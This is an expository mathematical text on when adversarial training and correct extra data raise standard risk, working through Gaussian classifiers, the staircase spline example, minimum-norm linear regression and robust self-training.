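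- With a medium adversary, where $\epsilon$ lies between $\delta_2$ times the largest class mean and the smallest class mean, more data helps, then hurts, then helps again. The proof assumes that all features have the same ratio of mean to noise. The harmful stage becomes arbitrarily long as $\epsilon$ approaches the class mean from below, if all features are alike.
- With a strong adversary, where $\epsilon$ is at least as large as every class mean, more data hurts beyond some sample size.

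With the correct minimiser the medium regime, as they define it, disappears. The gain of a feature is

$$W\theta^*_j\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,(\theta^*_j-\epsilon)}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt n\,(\theta^*_j+\epsilon)}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi=1-\bar\Phi$. If $\epsilon\le\theta^*_j$, the first term never falls as $n$ grows and the second, which is subtracted, always shrinks. More data therefore helps all the way up to $\epsilon=\theta^*_j$. Above that point it helps until $n$ reaches

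$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\epsilon\theta^*_j}\ln\frac{\epsilon+\theta^*_j}{\epsilon-\theta^*_j}$$

and hurts from then on. For the feature in the table with $\epsilon=1.2$ the turning point is at $n=1$, so the harm starts immediately.

More data can still help, then harm, then help again, but here the cause is that the features differ in strength. Take three features with mean 0.5 and one with mean 1.1, all with noise 2, and let $\epsilon=1$ and $W=1$. The total gain rises from 0.67 with one example to 0.94 with four, falls to 0.76 with 64, then rises to 0.93 with 400 and approaches 1.1 with more data. The drop occurs while the classifier is learning to discard the three weak features. It needs more examples to reliably detect that the strong feature exceeds the cut-off.

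### Objections to the linear loss and the strong adversary

A linear loss is an odd measure of classification because it has no lower limit and keeps falling as margins grow on examples that the classifier already gets right. The loss can therefore rise or fall without any change in the number of mistakes.

However, the misclassification rate in the one-feature example shows the same pattern. If the adversarially trained classifier guesses at random when its weight is zero, its standard error at $\epsilon=1.2$ rises from 36% with one training example to 49% with 100, while the error under ordinary training falls from 27% to 16%.

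Min and colleagues reply with a two-dimensional construction that uses the 0-1 loss itself. Each horizontal position $1,2,\dots,N$ has a positive point at height $\mu$ and a negative point at height $-\mu$, with $\mu<\tfrac14$, and all $2N$ points are equally likely. The classifier is a step function that predicts $+1$ above its graph and $-1$ below it. Among the functions with the lowest robust training error, the learner picks the one with the least total area between its graph and the horizontal axis. The standard error is zero for every sample size if $\epsilon<2\mu$, but it rises with every additional example if $2\mu<\epsilon\le\tfrac12$.

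In a column with no training data, the boundary stays at height zero and separates the two points correctly. If the column contains a positive training example, the boundary must drop to $\mu-\epsilon$ to classify that example correctly after a downward shift of almost $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon>2\mu$, this height is below the column's negative point at $-\mu$, so that point is misclassified. Every column with a training example therefore has one of its two points misclassified, which gives an expected standard error of $\tfrac12\big(1-(1-1/N)^n\big)$. With 100 columns, that is 0.5% after one example and 32% after 100. The 0-1 loss isn't convex, but Min and colleagues derive the exact minimiser by hand, so here too the error can't come from a failure of optimisation.

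That answers the complaint about the linear loss, but not the more serious objection that a strong adversary can erase the difference between the classes. If $\epsilon$ is at least as large as every class mean, the adversary can centre both Gaussian clusters on the origin, and no classifier has a robust error below 50%. A weight of zero is then optimal for the robust problem, and more data hurts standard accuracy only because it brings the learner closer to that weight. The columns have the same problem, since the harm begins exactly when the adversary can push a positive point past its negative neighbour. In both cases the standard and robust objectives conflict, and they would still conflict with unlimited data.

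Min and colleagues concede part of this in the version published in 2021. They include the strong regime mainly for completeness, and remark that perturbations in practice don't usually exceed the signal. But a perturbation may well exceed the signal in some features and not in others. Examples are the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, which have mean $\eta$ against a perturbation radius of $2\eta$, and the four unequal features above.

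Some simulations also show harm when $\epsilon$ is smaller than the class mean. Min and colleagues train a threshold classifier with the 0-1 loss on one-dimensional clusters with mean 1 and noise 1. For $\epsilon$ between 0.7 and 1.0, its standard error rises with more data and then falls. This is the best support for their medium regime, because it measures misclassification directly. They also train a support vector machine, a linear classifier with a convex loss, on two features with mean 1, and at $\epsilon=0.7$ its test loss keeps rising as data is added. This result is harder to interpret, because the loss may be rising without more points being misclassified. The two features are interchangeable, so with enough data the weights should still point in the best standard direction, but they may be getting shorter, which would raise the loss.

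The published version's evidence from real images includes the MNIST experiments of Tsipras and colleagues. Raghunathan and colleagues had already attributed the loss of accuracy on the full training set in those experiments to incomplete optimisation.

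## Fitting a staircase function: adversarial training that raises standard risk

In the Gaussian examples, extra data lowered standard accuracy mostly when the adversary was strong enough to hide a useful feature, which put accuracy and robustness in conflict. In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues built a regression problem without that conflict. The true function is both accurate and robust, the model class contains it, and training is convex, yet adversarial training has higher standard risk than standard training on small samples. The problem has one input and one output, so the whole mechanism can be plotted.

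### The data

The true function is a staircase with $s$ steps, centred on the integers $0,1,\dots,s-1$. Drawing one training example takes three steps:

1. Pick a step $k$ at random. The first five steps have weight $1/5$ each and every later step has weight 0.01. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the probabilities.
2. Set $x=k$ with probability $1-q$, where $q$ is close to zero. Otherwise set $x=k-\epsilon$ or $x=k+\epsilon$ with equal probability, for some $\epsilon$ below ½.
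3. Set $y=mk+\sigma g$, where $m$ is the slope of the staircase and $g$ is a standard normal number.

The true function is thus $f^*(x)=m\lfloor x\rceil$, where $\lfloor x\rceil$ is the integer nearest to $x$. The adversary may replace $x$ with any of the three points around that integer:

$$T(x)=\{\lfloor x\rceil-\epsilon,\ \lfloor x\rceil,\ \lfloor x\rceil+\epsilon\}.$$

These sets never overlap and $f^*$ is constant on each of them, so the perturbations are consistent. Standard and adversarial training therefore both recover $f^*$ with unlimited data.

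Let $m=1$. The staircase equals the line $y=x$ at the integers, and nearly all inputs are integers. The line is wrong only on the rare perturbed inputs, where it is off by $\epsilon$, so its average squared error (ignoring noise) is $q\epsilon^2$. The line predicts very well and is easy to learn, but it isn't robust, because a robust predictor has to be flat around every integer and climb in between.

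The 2019 paper does not state its values of $s$, $q$, $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$. Its lowest plotted test errors are near 0.01, which suggests that $\sigma$ is about 0.1, because expected squared error on noisy targets cannot fall below $\sigma^2$. The public code for the 2020 follow-up by Raghunathan and colleagues includes spline simulations. The worked numbers below use $s=10$, $q=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. With these values, the first five steps have 95% of the probability, and each later step has just under 1%.

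### Two ways to fit a spline

The models are cubic splines, curves made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. Raghunathan and colleagues put a knot at each of the $3s$ possible inputs, so the spline can match the staircase at every input. Any such spline has the form $f_\theta(x)=\Phi(x)^\top\theta$, where $\Phi(x)$ contains the values at $x$ of $3s+2$ fixed bump-shaped functions called B-splines. The model is therefore linear in $\theta$ and has 32 parameters when the staircase has ten steps.

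The regulariser penalises curvature:

$$\int f_\theta''(t)^2\,dt=\theta^\top\Omega\,\theta,\qquad \Omega_{ij}=\int\Phi_i''(t)\,\Phi_j''(t)\,dt.$$

A straight line has no curvature and costs nothing, however steep it is.

Standard training minimises the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda\,\theta^\top\Omega\,\theta$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $\Phi(X)$ be the matrix whose rows are $\Phi(x_1)^\top,\dots,\Phi(x_n)^\top$, and let $\mathbf y$ be the vector of targets. Setting the derivative to zero gives a linear system with the solution

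$$\hat\theta_{\text{std}}=\big(\Phi(X)^\top\Phi(X)+\lambda\Omega\big)^{-1}\Phi(X)^\top\mathbf y.$$

The inverse exists whenever the sample contains at least two different inputs, because the penalty is zero only for straight lines and two points determine a line.

Robust training replaces each squared error with the largest of three:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{rob}}\in\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\tilde x\in T(x_i)}\big(\Phi(\tilde x)^\top\theta-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\theta^\top\Omega\,\theta.$$

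Because of the maximum, the problem can't be solved as a single linear system, but it is still convex. It is equivalent to minimising $\sum_i t_i+\lambda\,\theta^\top\Omega\,\theta$ over $\theta$ and $t_1,\dots,t_n$, subject to $(\Phi(\tilde x)^\top\theta-y_i)^2\le t_i$ for each of the three points $\tilde x$ in $T(x_i)$. Raghunathan and colleagues enter the maximum directly into CVXPY, a Python library that passes convex problems to a solver. The solver accounts for all three points exactly, so training uses no approximate attack such as PGD.

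Raghunathan and colleagues define $\Omega$ by the integral above, but describe their implementation as taking second-order finite differences of the parameters, of the form $\theta_{j-1}-2\theta_j+\theta_{j+1}$. That shortcut is meant for evenly spaced knots, and these knots come in tight groups of three. *General P-Splines for Non-Uniform B-Splines* (2022) shows that the difference penalty fails to control roughness when knots are uneven. The problem is less severe on this grid. A B-spline curve is a straight line exactly when each parameter is a linear function of the average of three consecutive knots. Here those averages are evenly spaced at $0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23,1$ and so on, whatever $\epsilon$ is, so the shortcut does not penalise straight lines in the interior. It does penalise them at the two ends of the range, where software usually repeats the boundary knot. Computing the integral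 avoids the problem.

### Why each method has its own penalty strength

For each method and sample size, Raghunathan and colleagues try a grid of values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the lowest standard test error. If $\lambda$ is too small, the spline fits the noise in the targets, and if it is too large, the spline is too smooth to follow the true function. The best value differs between the methods because the robust loss is larger and favours a more complicated curve. Using the same $\lambda$ for both could therefore put one at a disadvantage, much as a shared initialisation did to adversarial training on MNIST.

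Choosing $\lambda$ on the test distribution isn't possible in practice, but here it gives each method the best penalty in the grid, so a badly chosen penalty is a less likely explanation for the gap.

### How correct constraints spoil the fit

Suppose there is no noise and the sample contains the integers 0 to 4 but none of the five rare steps. The line $y=x$ fits these points exactly and has no curvature. Standard training therefore returns this line for any positive $\lambda$, and the line is also correct at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

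When $\lambda$ is near zero, robust training fits its constraints closely, so the curve must pass through 15 points: height 0 at $-0.1$, 0 and 0.1, height 1 at 0.9, 1 and 1.1, and so on up to height 4 at 3.9, 4 and 4.1. All 15 lie on the true staircase. There is no data beyond 4.1, so the least curved continuation is a straight line with the curve's slope at that point. Because the curve is almost flat between 3.9 and 4.1, that slope is only about 0.03. The prediction at $x=9$ is therefore 4.16, while the true value is 9.

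Averaged over the input distribution, this robust fit has an excess squared error of about 0.49, compared with 0.0001 for the line. It does better than the line on perturbed inputs near the first five steps, but inputs near those steps make up only 1% of the data, and the line's predictions there are off by only 0.1.

A single extra point can do similar damage. In their 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues study a noiseless staircase of ten steps whose training set is again the integers 0 to 4. They add one correct point at a time and find that points halfway along a step, at 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5, sharply raise the error by changing the direction in which the spline extrapolates. Adding another integer changes nothing, because it already lies on the line. Solving for the least curved spline through the six points gives these values:

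| Added point | Slope beyond the data | Prediction at $x=9$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| Height 2 at 2.5 | 0.45 | 6.3 |
| Height 3 at 3.5 | 2.57 | 16.9 |
| Height 4 at 4.5 | −0.18 | 3.2 |

The error can be in either direction. The point at x = 3.5 pulls the curve below the line, so the curve has to rise steeply to reach height 4 at x = 4, and it continues at that slope beyond the point.

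Most of the harm comes from extrapolation. Adding one example from step 9 to the sample in the three-point version forces the robust curve to rise from 4 to 9 across the gap. The curve still bends too much, predicting about 4.5 at $x=5$, but its excess error falls from 0.49 to about 0.007. If the only missing step has observed neighbours on both sides, as step 3 might between 2 and 4, the curve is at almost exactly the right height there because of symmetry.

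### What the simulations found

The simulations, which use noisy targets and random samples, match this account. At $n=40$, Raghunathan and colleagues show that the standard fit is nearly straight, while the robust fit forms a staircase and generalises poorly. In their plots for roughly 100 to 1,000 samples, the test mean squared error of robust training starts less than 0.03 above that of standard training. The gap closes as $n$ grows, and robust training eventually has the lower error. At $n=25{,}000$ both fits are good and the robust one is still slightly better.

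The sample size at which the gap closes is consistent with how rare the later steps are. With ten steps, a sample of 40 misses step 9 with probability 68%, a sample of 100 with probability 38%, and a sample of 1,000 almost never. Once the sample includes every step, fitting the robust curve no longer requires extrapolation.

The late advantage of robust training has a different cause, which is that robust training enforces the flatness of step 9 from a single example at 9. To learn this flatness from ordinary examples, standard training must see inputs such as 9.1, and with $q=0.01$ only one example in 21,000 falls there. The advantage is small because a predictor that is right at all the integers can gain at most about $q\epsilon^2$ from also getting the perturbed inputs right.

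The penalty term $\theta^\top\Omega\theta$ supports the complexity explanation. It is larger for the robust fit at every sample size, while for the standard fit it starts small and grows with more data as the curve begins to follow the true staircase. The two methods have similar standard training errors, so almost all of the gap in standard test error comes from generalisation. Robust training still has lower robust error than standard training throughout, on both the training set and the test set.

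Raghunathan and colleagues also try ordinary data augmentation, which samples points from $T(x)$ and adds them to the training set with the correct target. This is less demanding than minimising the robust loss, which depends on the worst of three points, because the fit only has to do well on the sampled points on average. Augmentation still raises the standard error on small samples in a similar way, so the increase does not require the maximum in the robust loss. Fitting the perturbed points by either method raises the error when the sample contains too few steps.

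### Letting the straight line label more inputs

If the trouble is that the sample lacks some steps, more inputs should help. They don't need labels here, because the standard fit already predicts well at integers outside its training set. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore use self-training, as in the Gaussian problem. They use the standard spline to predict targets for the unlabelled inputs, then run robust training on all the data, a method called robust self-training.

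With 1,000 unlabelled inputs, the resulting spline has about the same standard test error as standard training on the same labels. Its robust error is lower than that of either standard or robust training, so the gain in standard accuracy doesn't reduce robustness.

A thousand inputs contain about nine or ten from each rare step, so the robust curve now has a flat section at every step, at the height the straight line predicts. The predicted targets are slightly wrong on perturbed unlabelled inputs. At $x=7.1$, for example, the line gives 7.1 but the true value is 7. At $q=0.01$, this affects about ten inputs in a thousand.

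In the Gaussian problem, self-training worked because wrong labels mostly shrank the estimated weights, which changes no prediction. Here it works because the staircase was built so that its values at the integers all lie on one line, which makes the standard fit correct even at integers missing from its training data. If the staircase became steeper after step 4, the standard fit would assign wrong heights to the later steps, and robust training would reproduce those errors because the unlabelled inputs contain no information about a step's height.

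### A staircase with no slope

Setting $m=0$ reverses the result. Robust training then has lower standard error at every sample size in the plots, though by less than 0.002. In this case the true function is zero everywhere, and the simplest possible spline is also perfectly robust.

The benefit arises because the sample is noisy. The curvature penalty does not penalise slope, so a heavily regularised standard fit is a line whose slope depends on that noise. Raghunathan and colleagues observe that such a fit has a small penalty term but a high test error, because its slope is wrong. The robust loss does penalise slope, since the worst point in each set adds $\epsilon|b|$ to the absolute residual for a line with slope $b$, as in the formula for linear models.

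This can remove the slope completely. Let $\lambda$ be so large that the robust fit is a straight line, let $k_i$ be the step of example $i$, and let $r_i=y_i-\bar y$ be the distance of its target from the sample mean. The robust fit is exactly horizontal whenever

$$\Big|\sum_i r_ik_i\Big|\le\epsilon\sum_i|r_i|.$$

The left side measures how strongly the noise lines up with the inputs by chance. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the condition holds in about 35% of samples of size 100 and 85% of samples of size 1,000. An ordinary least-squares line almost never has a slope of exactly zero.

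Noise therefore plays opposite parts in the two versions:

| | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| $m=1$ | Robust training hurts on small samples | It still hurts |
| $m=0$ | Robust training helps | No difference |

In the bottom right cell, Raghunathan and colleagues write that both methods find the zero function from a single example. For standard training, this depends on how the solver breaks ties, because every line through one point has zero curvature. With two or more different inputs, both methods always find the zero function.

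The rows differ only in the complexity of the true function, with the same adversary, input distribution and model class. Whether the extra constraints help or hurt depends on whether the simplest function that satisfies them resembles the true function at inputs outside the sample.

### How far to trust the result

Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the problem to produce the effect. They concentrate the probability on five steps to exaggerate the difference on small samples, and keep that number fixed to highlight the bad extrapolation. The problem is one-dimensional, and the 2019 evidence for harm is a set of simulations in a short workshop paper. One example is enough to refute the idea that a true constraint can only help, but it doesn't show how often such constraints hurt in real data.

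The tuning of $\lambda$ raises a more technical doubt. If $\lambda$ is large enough, robust training must also return a straight line, which on noiseless data is the same line that standard training returns. The line $y=x$ has a worst-case residual of $\epsilon$ at every example, and no other line has a lower total loss provided that the observed steps lie, on average, more than $\epsilon$ from their median, as they do in nearly every sample. A robust estimator with a freely chosen $\lambda$ could therefore match standard training by fitting this line instead of flat steps. Noise hardly changes this, since at $\sigma=\epsilon=0.1$ it lowers the slope of the robust line by only about 0.3% in large samples.

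The gap reported after tuning thus probably arose because either the grid, which the paper doesn't list, stopped short of such large values, or the finite-difference penalty is nonzero for straight lines near the ends. The mechanism still holds, but standard error rises when robust training flattens the steps. Someone who cared only about standard error could remove that increase with stronger regularisation, but would also lose most of the robustness.

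In the 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues avoid this difficulty by removing $\lambda$. They compare the least curved splines that fit their constraints exactly, and prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large. The robust fit must be flat from $k$ to $k+\epsilon$ for every observed step $k$, so its slope at the end of the last interval is exactly zero and its least curved continuation is a horizontal line. The upper half of the steps has a total probability of $c/s$, for a constant $c$ below 1, and the sample size grows in proportion to $s$. The sample therefore misses the upper half altogether with a probability that doesn't vanish as $s$ grows, and the horizontal line is then wrong there by up to about $s/2$.

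Squaring these errors and weighting them by $c/s$ shows that the robust fit's standard risk grows at least in proportion to $s$. The standard fit is usually the line $y=x$, and its risk shrinks to zero at least as fast as $1/s$. The ratio of the robust fit's risk to the standard fit's risk therefore grows at least in proportion to $s^2$.

The theorem proves the effect instead of simulating it, but its assumptions are even more extreme. To keep perturbed points out of the standard sample, it sets their probability at about $s^{-8}$, which is one in a hundred million for ten steps. Like the simulations, it also relies on a curvature penalty that happens to extrapolate correctly from the integers and badly from the flattened steps. A penalty on the distance from the line $y=x$ would favour the right heights at unseen steps even after the observed ones were flattened. An exact analysis of linear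 regression can show whether the harm requires a staircase or only a mismatch between what the regulariser penalises and what the standard risk measures.

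## Minimum-norm linear regression: how correct extra data can raise the risk

The same harm can occur in plain linear regression, without a staircase or a spline. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) study the case with more parameters than training points, and add data points whose targets are exactly right. They derive a formula for the resulting change in standard risk, which shows when the risk goes up. The formula also led them to a form of robust training that provably never raises standard risk.

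### Two minimum-norm fits

The targets follow $y=x^\top\theta^*$ without noise. Let $X_{\text{std}}$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let $y_{\text{std}}$ be the vector of their targets. Many parameter vectors fit such a sample perfectly, and the standard estimator is the shortest of them:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{std}}=\arg\min_\theta\{\|\theta\|_2:\ X_{\text{std}}\theta=y_{\text{std}}\}.$$

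Song, Gu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* that gradient descent on the squared loss converges to this vector if it starts from zero. The augmented estimator $\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}$ is the shortest vector that fits both the training data and some extra inputs, which are consistent perturbations of the training inputs and keep the original targets. Let $X_{\text{ext}}$ be the matrix whose rows are these extra inputs.

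If $X_{\text{ext}}$ contains every allowed perturbation of the training inputs, $\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}$ is the minimum-norm solution of adversarial training. The true parameters fit all the perturbed points, so the minimum robust training loss is zero, and only vectors that fit all those points reach it. Both estimators have closed forms, so any increase in risk cannot be due to a failed optimiser.

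On a fresh input the prediction error is $x^\top(\theta-\theta^*)$, so the standard risk is

$$R_{\text{std}}(\theta)=(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ determines how much an error in each direction costs, whereas the minimum-norm rule treats all directions alike.

### An example with three parameters

The following example is a variation on one in the paper. Let $\theta^*=(1,\,0.2,\,1)$, and let the only training input be $(0,0,1)$, whose target is 1. The adversary may add the vector $\delta=(1,1,-1.2)$ to any input. This never changes the target, because $\delta^\top\theta^*=1+0.2-1.2=0$. The perturbed copy of the training input is $(1,1,-0.2)$, and its target is still 1.

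The original input determines only the third coefficient, so the standard estimator is $(0,0,1)$. The perturbed copy also requires the first two coefficients to sum to 1.2. The minimum-norm solution splits this sum equally, which gives $(0.6,\,0.6,\,1)$.

The true values of these two coefficients are 1 and 0.2. Fitting the extra point therefore reduces the error in the first coefficient from 1 to 0.4, but increases the error in the second from 0.2 to 0.4. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the inputs vary along each coordinate:

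| $\Sigma$ (diagonal entries) | Standard risk without the extra point | Standard risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 1 | $0.1\times1^2+0.2^2=0.14$ | $0.1\times0.4^2+0.4^2=0.176$ |
| 1, 1, 1 | $1^2+0.2^2=1.04$ | $0.4^2+0.4^2=0.32$ |

Write $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the first two diagonal entries. When $\theta_1^*+\theta_2^*$ is positive, the extra point raises the risk exactly if

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1^*-3\theta_2^*)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1^*-\theta_2^*).$$

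With the coefficients above, this means $\lambda_1$ must be less than a seventh of $\lambda_2$. If the second coefficient were between ⅓ and 3, the extra point would be harmless for any variances.

The augmented estimator does gain robustness. Adding $\delta$ to an input shifts the standard estimator's prediction by $-1.2$, which gives it a robust risk of about 1.60 when the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero. The augmented estimator's prediction doesn't change, so its robust risk equals its standard risk, 0.176. Augmentation therefore lowers the robust risk but raises the standard risk, even though both are zero for $\theta^*$.

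### The formula for the change in risk

Let $\Pi_{\text{std}}^\perp$ be the projection onto the null space of $X_{\text{std}}$, which consists of all directions perpendicular to every training input. The sample contains no information about these components of $\theta$, and the minimum-norm rule sets them to zero. In all other directions, noiseless data determine $\theta$ exactly. The error is therefore the part of $\theta^*$ that lies in the null space. With $\Pi_{\text{aug}}^\perp$ defined in the same way for the original and extra inputs together,

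$$\theta^*-\hat\theta_{\text{std}}=\Pi_{\text{std}}^\perp\theta^*,\qquad \theta^*-\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}=\Pi_{\text{aug}}^\perp\theta^*.$$

Extra inputs can only shrink the null space, so the standard estimator's error splits into two perpendicular parts, $\Pi_{\text{std}}^\perp\theta^*=v+w$, where

$$v=\Pi_{\text{std}}^\perp\Pi_{\text{aug}}\theta^*,\qquad w=\Pi_{\text{aug}}^\perp\theta^*,\qquad \Pi_{\text{aug}}=I-\Pi_{\text{aug}}^\perp.$$

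The vector $v$ is what the extra data reveal about $\theta^*$, and $w$ is what remains unknown. Substituting both errors into the risk gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

$$R_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})-R_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})=(v+w)^\top\Sigma(v+w)-w^\top\Sigma w=v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term is the benefit of learning $v$ and cannot be negative, but the second term can. On an input $x$, the standard estimator misses two pieces of the target, $x^\top v$ and $x^\top w$, and $w^\top\Sigma v$ is the average of their product. When this average is negative, the two pieces tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel. Learning $v$ alone removes the cancellation and leaves the full error from $w$.

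In the example, $v=(0.6,0.6,0)$ and $w=(0.4,-0.4,0)$, so the standard estimator is missing two pieces, $0.6(x_1+x_2)$ and $0.4(x_1-x_2)$. When $x_1$ hardly varies, these are close to $0.6x_2$ and $-0.4x_2$, and the net error is only about $0.2x_2$. Adding the extra point removes the first piece from the error and leaves about $-0.4x_2$. The two terms of the theorem are 0.396 and $-0.432$. Their sum, $-0.036$, is the standard estimator's risk of 0.14 minus the risk of 0.176 with the extra point.

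Because $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular, adding correct data never moves the estimator further from $\theta^*$ in Euclidean distance. The risk can still rise because it weights the parameter errors by $\Sigma$.

The harm also depends on how $\theta^*$ is aligned with $\Sigma$. If $\theta^*$ is equally likely to point in any direction, independently of the null-space parts of the extra inputs, the second term averages to zero, so correct extra data reduce the risk on average. They raise it on average only if $\theta^*$ resembles the one in the example, with a large coefficient where inputs vary little and a small one where they vary a lot.

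### When correct data are safe

The formula gives three conditions, each sufficient to prevent an increase in standard risk:

- $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. The second term is then $2w^\top v$, which is zero.
- The original and extra inputs together span the whole space. Nothing remains unknown, so $w=0$.
- There is a single extra input, and its projection onto the null space of $X_{\text{std}}$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. Then $\Sigma v$ is a multiple of $v$, and $w^\top\Sigma v$ is again zero.

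The paper's main text states the third condition for the extra input itself, but the proof in its appendix uses the projection. The main-text version is not enough to prevent the risk from rising. For example, with the training input $(1,1,1)$, $\theta^*=(2,3,-5)$, and a diagonal $\Sigma$ with entries 1, 2 and 1, the extra input $(1,0,0)$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, but adding it with its correct target of 2 raises the risk from 47 to 48.

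For a single extra input there is also an exact test. If $u$ is its projection onto the null space of $X_{\text{std}}$, and $u^\top\theta^*$ is not zero, the extra point does no harm exactly when

$$\frac{u^\top\Sigma u}{u^\top u}\le 2\,\frac{u^\top\Sigma\,\Pi_{\text{std}}^\perp\theta^*}{u^\top\theta^*}.$$

In the three-parameter example $u=(1,1,0)$. The left side is 0.55 and the right side is 0.5, so the point fails narrowly.

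Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that a large increase in risk requires a true parameter vector that is much more complex than the standard fit. If the risk rises by more than $c$, then $\|\theta^*\|_2^2-\|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}\|_2^2$ must exceed $\gamma c$, for some positive $\gamma$ that depends on the inputs and $\Sigma$. A short argument shows that $\gamma$ can be one over the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ of $\Sigma$:

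$$R_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})-R_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})\le w^\top\Sigma w\le\lambda_{\max}\|w\|_2^2\le\lambda_{\max}\big(\|\theta^*\|_2^2-\|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}\|_2^2\big).$$

The last step holds because $\theta^*$ is the sum of the perpendicular vectors $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$, $v$ and $w$. When $\Sigma$ is the identity, extra data do not raise the risk for any $\theta^*$, so complexity alone is not enough to cause harm.

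### Other norms and other constraints

An example in the paper's appendix shows that the effect also occurs with the estimator that minimises the sum of absolute values, $\|\theta\|_1$, instead of the Euclidean norm. In one version, the possible inputs are $(1.5,1,0)$, $(0,1,1.5)$ and $(1.5,0,1)$, and $\theta^*=(1,1,1)$, so every target is 2.5. The adversary can replace either of the first two inputs with the other, and the sample contains only the first.

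The standard estimator, $(\tfrac53,0,0)$, is right on the third input but predicts 0 on the second. The augmented estimator, $(0,2.5,0)$, does the reverse. If the third input is ten times as common as the second, augmentation makes the standard risk ten times as high.

Imposing a true constraint can also raise the risk, even without perturbed copies of the data. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies noiseless minimum-norm regression in which one feature $s$ is redundant because it is an exact linear function of the others. Ignoring $s$ makes a model robust to changes in it and discards no information about the target. In one example, the target is $2z_1+2z_2$, the redundant feature is $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$, and the only training example has $z=(1,0)$, $s=1$ and target 2.

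The minimum-norm fit is $2z_1$ without the redundant feature $s$ and $z_1+s=2z_1+\alpha z_2$ with it. If $\alpha=2$, the fit with $s$ is exactly right, and removing $s$ makes it wrong about $z_2$. If $\alpha=-2$, removing $s$ helps. As with perturbed copies, the constraint changes what the minimum-norm rule implies about a direction missing from the sample, which can make the fit better or worse.

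### Local and global parts of a spline

The staircase problem is an instance of this theory, because a spline is linear in its parameters. A change of variables, $\theta\to\Omega^{1/2}\theta$ and $\Phi(x)\to\Omega^{-1/2}\Phi(x)$, turns the curvature penalty $\theta^\top\Omega\,\theta$ into an ordinary squared length. (Strictly, $\Omega$ first needs a small extra penalty on straight lines. They have no curvature, so $\Omega$ has no inverse without it.)

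Raghunathan and colleagues compute $\Sigma$ in these variables for inputs spread evenly over the steps and find that its eigenvectors look like waves. Slow waves, which describe the global shape of the curve, have large eigenvalues, and fast waves, which describe local detail, have small ones. This follows from the penalty, because a wave of height $A$ and frequency $\omega$ has a second derivative of size $A\omega^2$. For the same curvature, a wave with half the frequency can be four times as high, which makes its mean square 16 times as large.

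The difference between the staircase and a straight line is mostly local detail. In the three-parameter example, the first coordinate, which has a large true coefficient and little variance, corresponds to this detail, and the second corresponds to the global shape. A perturbed point close to the training inputs has both a local and a global component, so the minimum-norm solution fits it partly by changing the global shape, where errors raise the risk more. A point further along the line, such as $x=5$ when the training inputs are 0 and 1, is almost entirely global and nearly perpendicular to the standard fit's error, which is why adding another integer left the spline unchanged.

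### Robust self-training as a projection

If the Euclidean norm is the wrong measure of distance, the remedy is to use $\Sigma$. Robust self-training does this by labelling extra inputs with the standard estimator, as in the staircase simulations. Its general objective has four parts, a standard loss and a robust loss on both the labelled and the unlabelled inputs. In noiseless linear regression, $\theta^*$ makes three of them zero, namely both losses on the labelled data and the requirement that predictions on unlabelled inputs don't change under perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues impose these as exact constraints. The generated labels may be wrong, so they only minimise the squared distance from them. With unlimited unlabelled inputs this distance is

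$$\mathbb E\big[(x^\top\theta-x^\top\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^2\big]=(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}}).$$

Let $C$ be the set of parameter vectors $\theta$ that fit the labelled data and whose predictions don't change under any allowed perturbation. Robust self-training picks the vector in $C$ closest to the standard estimator $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ in the distance weighted by $\Sigma$. A minimum-norm fit picks the shortest vector in $C$, which is also the closest to $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ in Euclidean distance.

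Computing the estimator is a little like adversarial training. The algorithm starts from $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$. In each round, it searches for a perturbation that changes the current predictions, adds a constraint that this perturbation must leave predictions unchanged, and solves the problem again. Each new constraint is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so the search ends after at most $d$ rounds.

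Their theorem says that robust self-training never has a higher standard risk than the estimator that supplied the labels, and that its robust risk equals its standard risk. Their proof uses optimality conditions and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but there is a shorter geometric one. Linear equations define $C$, so it is flat, and the line from $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ to its closest point $\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}$ meets $C$ at a right angle, as measured by $\Sigma$. Since $\theta^*$ also lies in $C$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

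$$R_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})=R_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})-(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}-\hat\theta_{\text{std}}).$$

The standard risk falls by exactly the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. A perturbation changes neither the prediction of $\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}$ nor the true target, so the robust risk of $\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}$ equals its standard risk.

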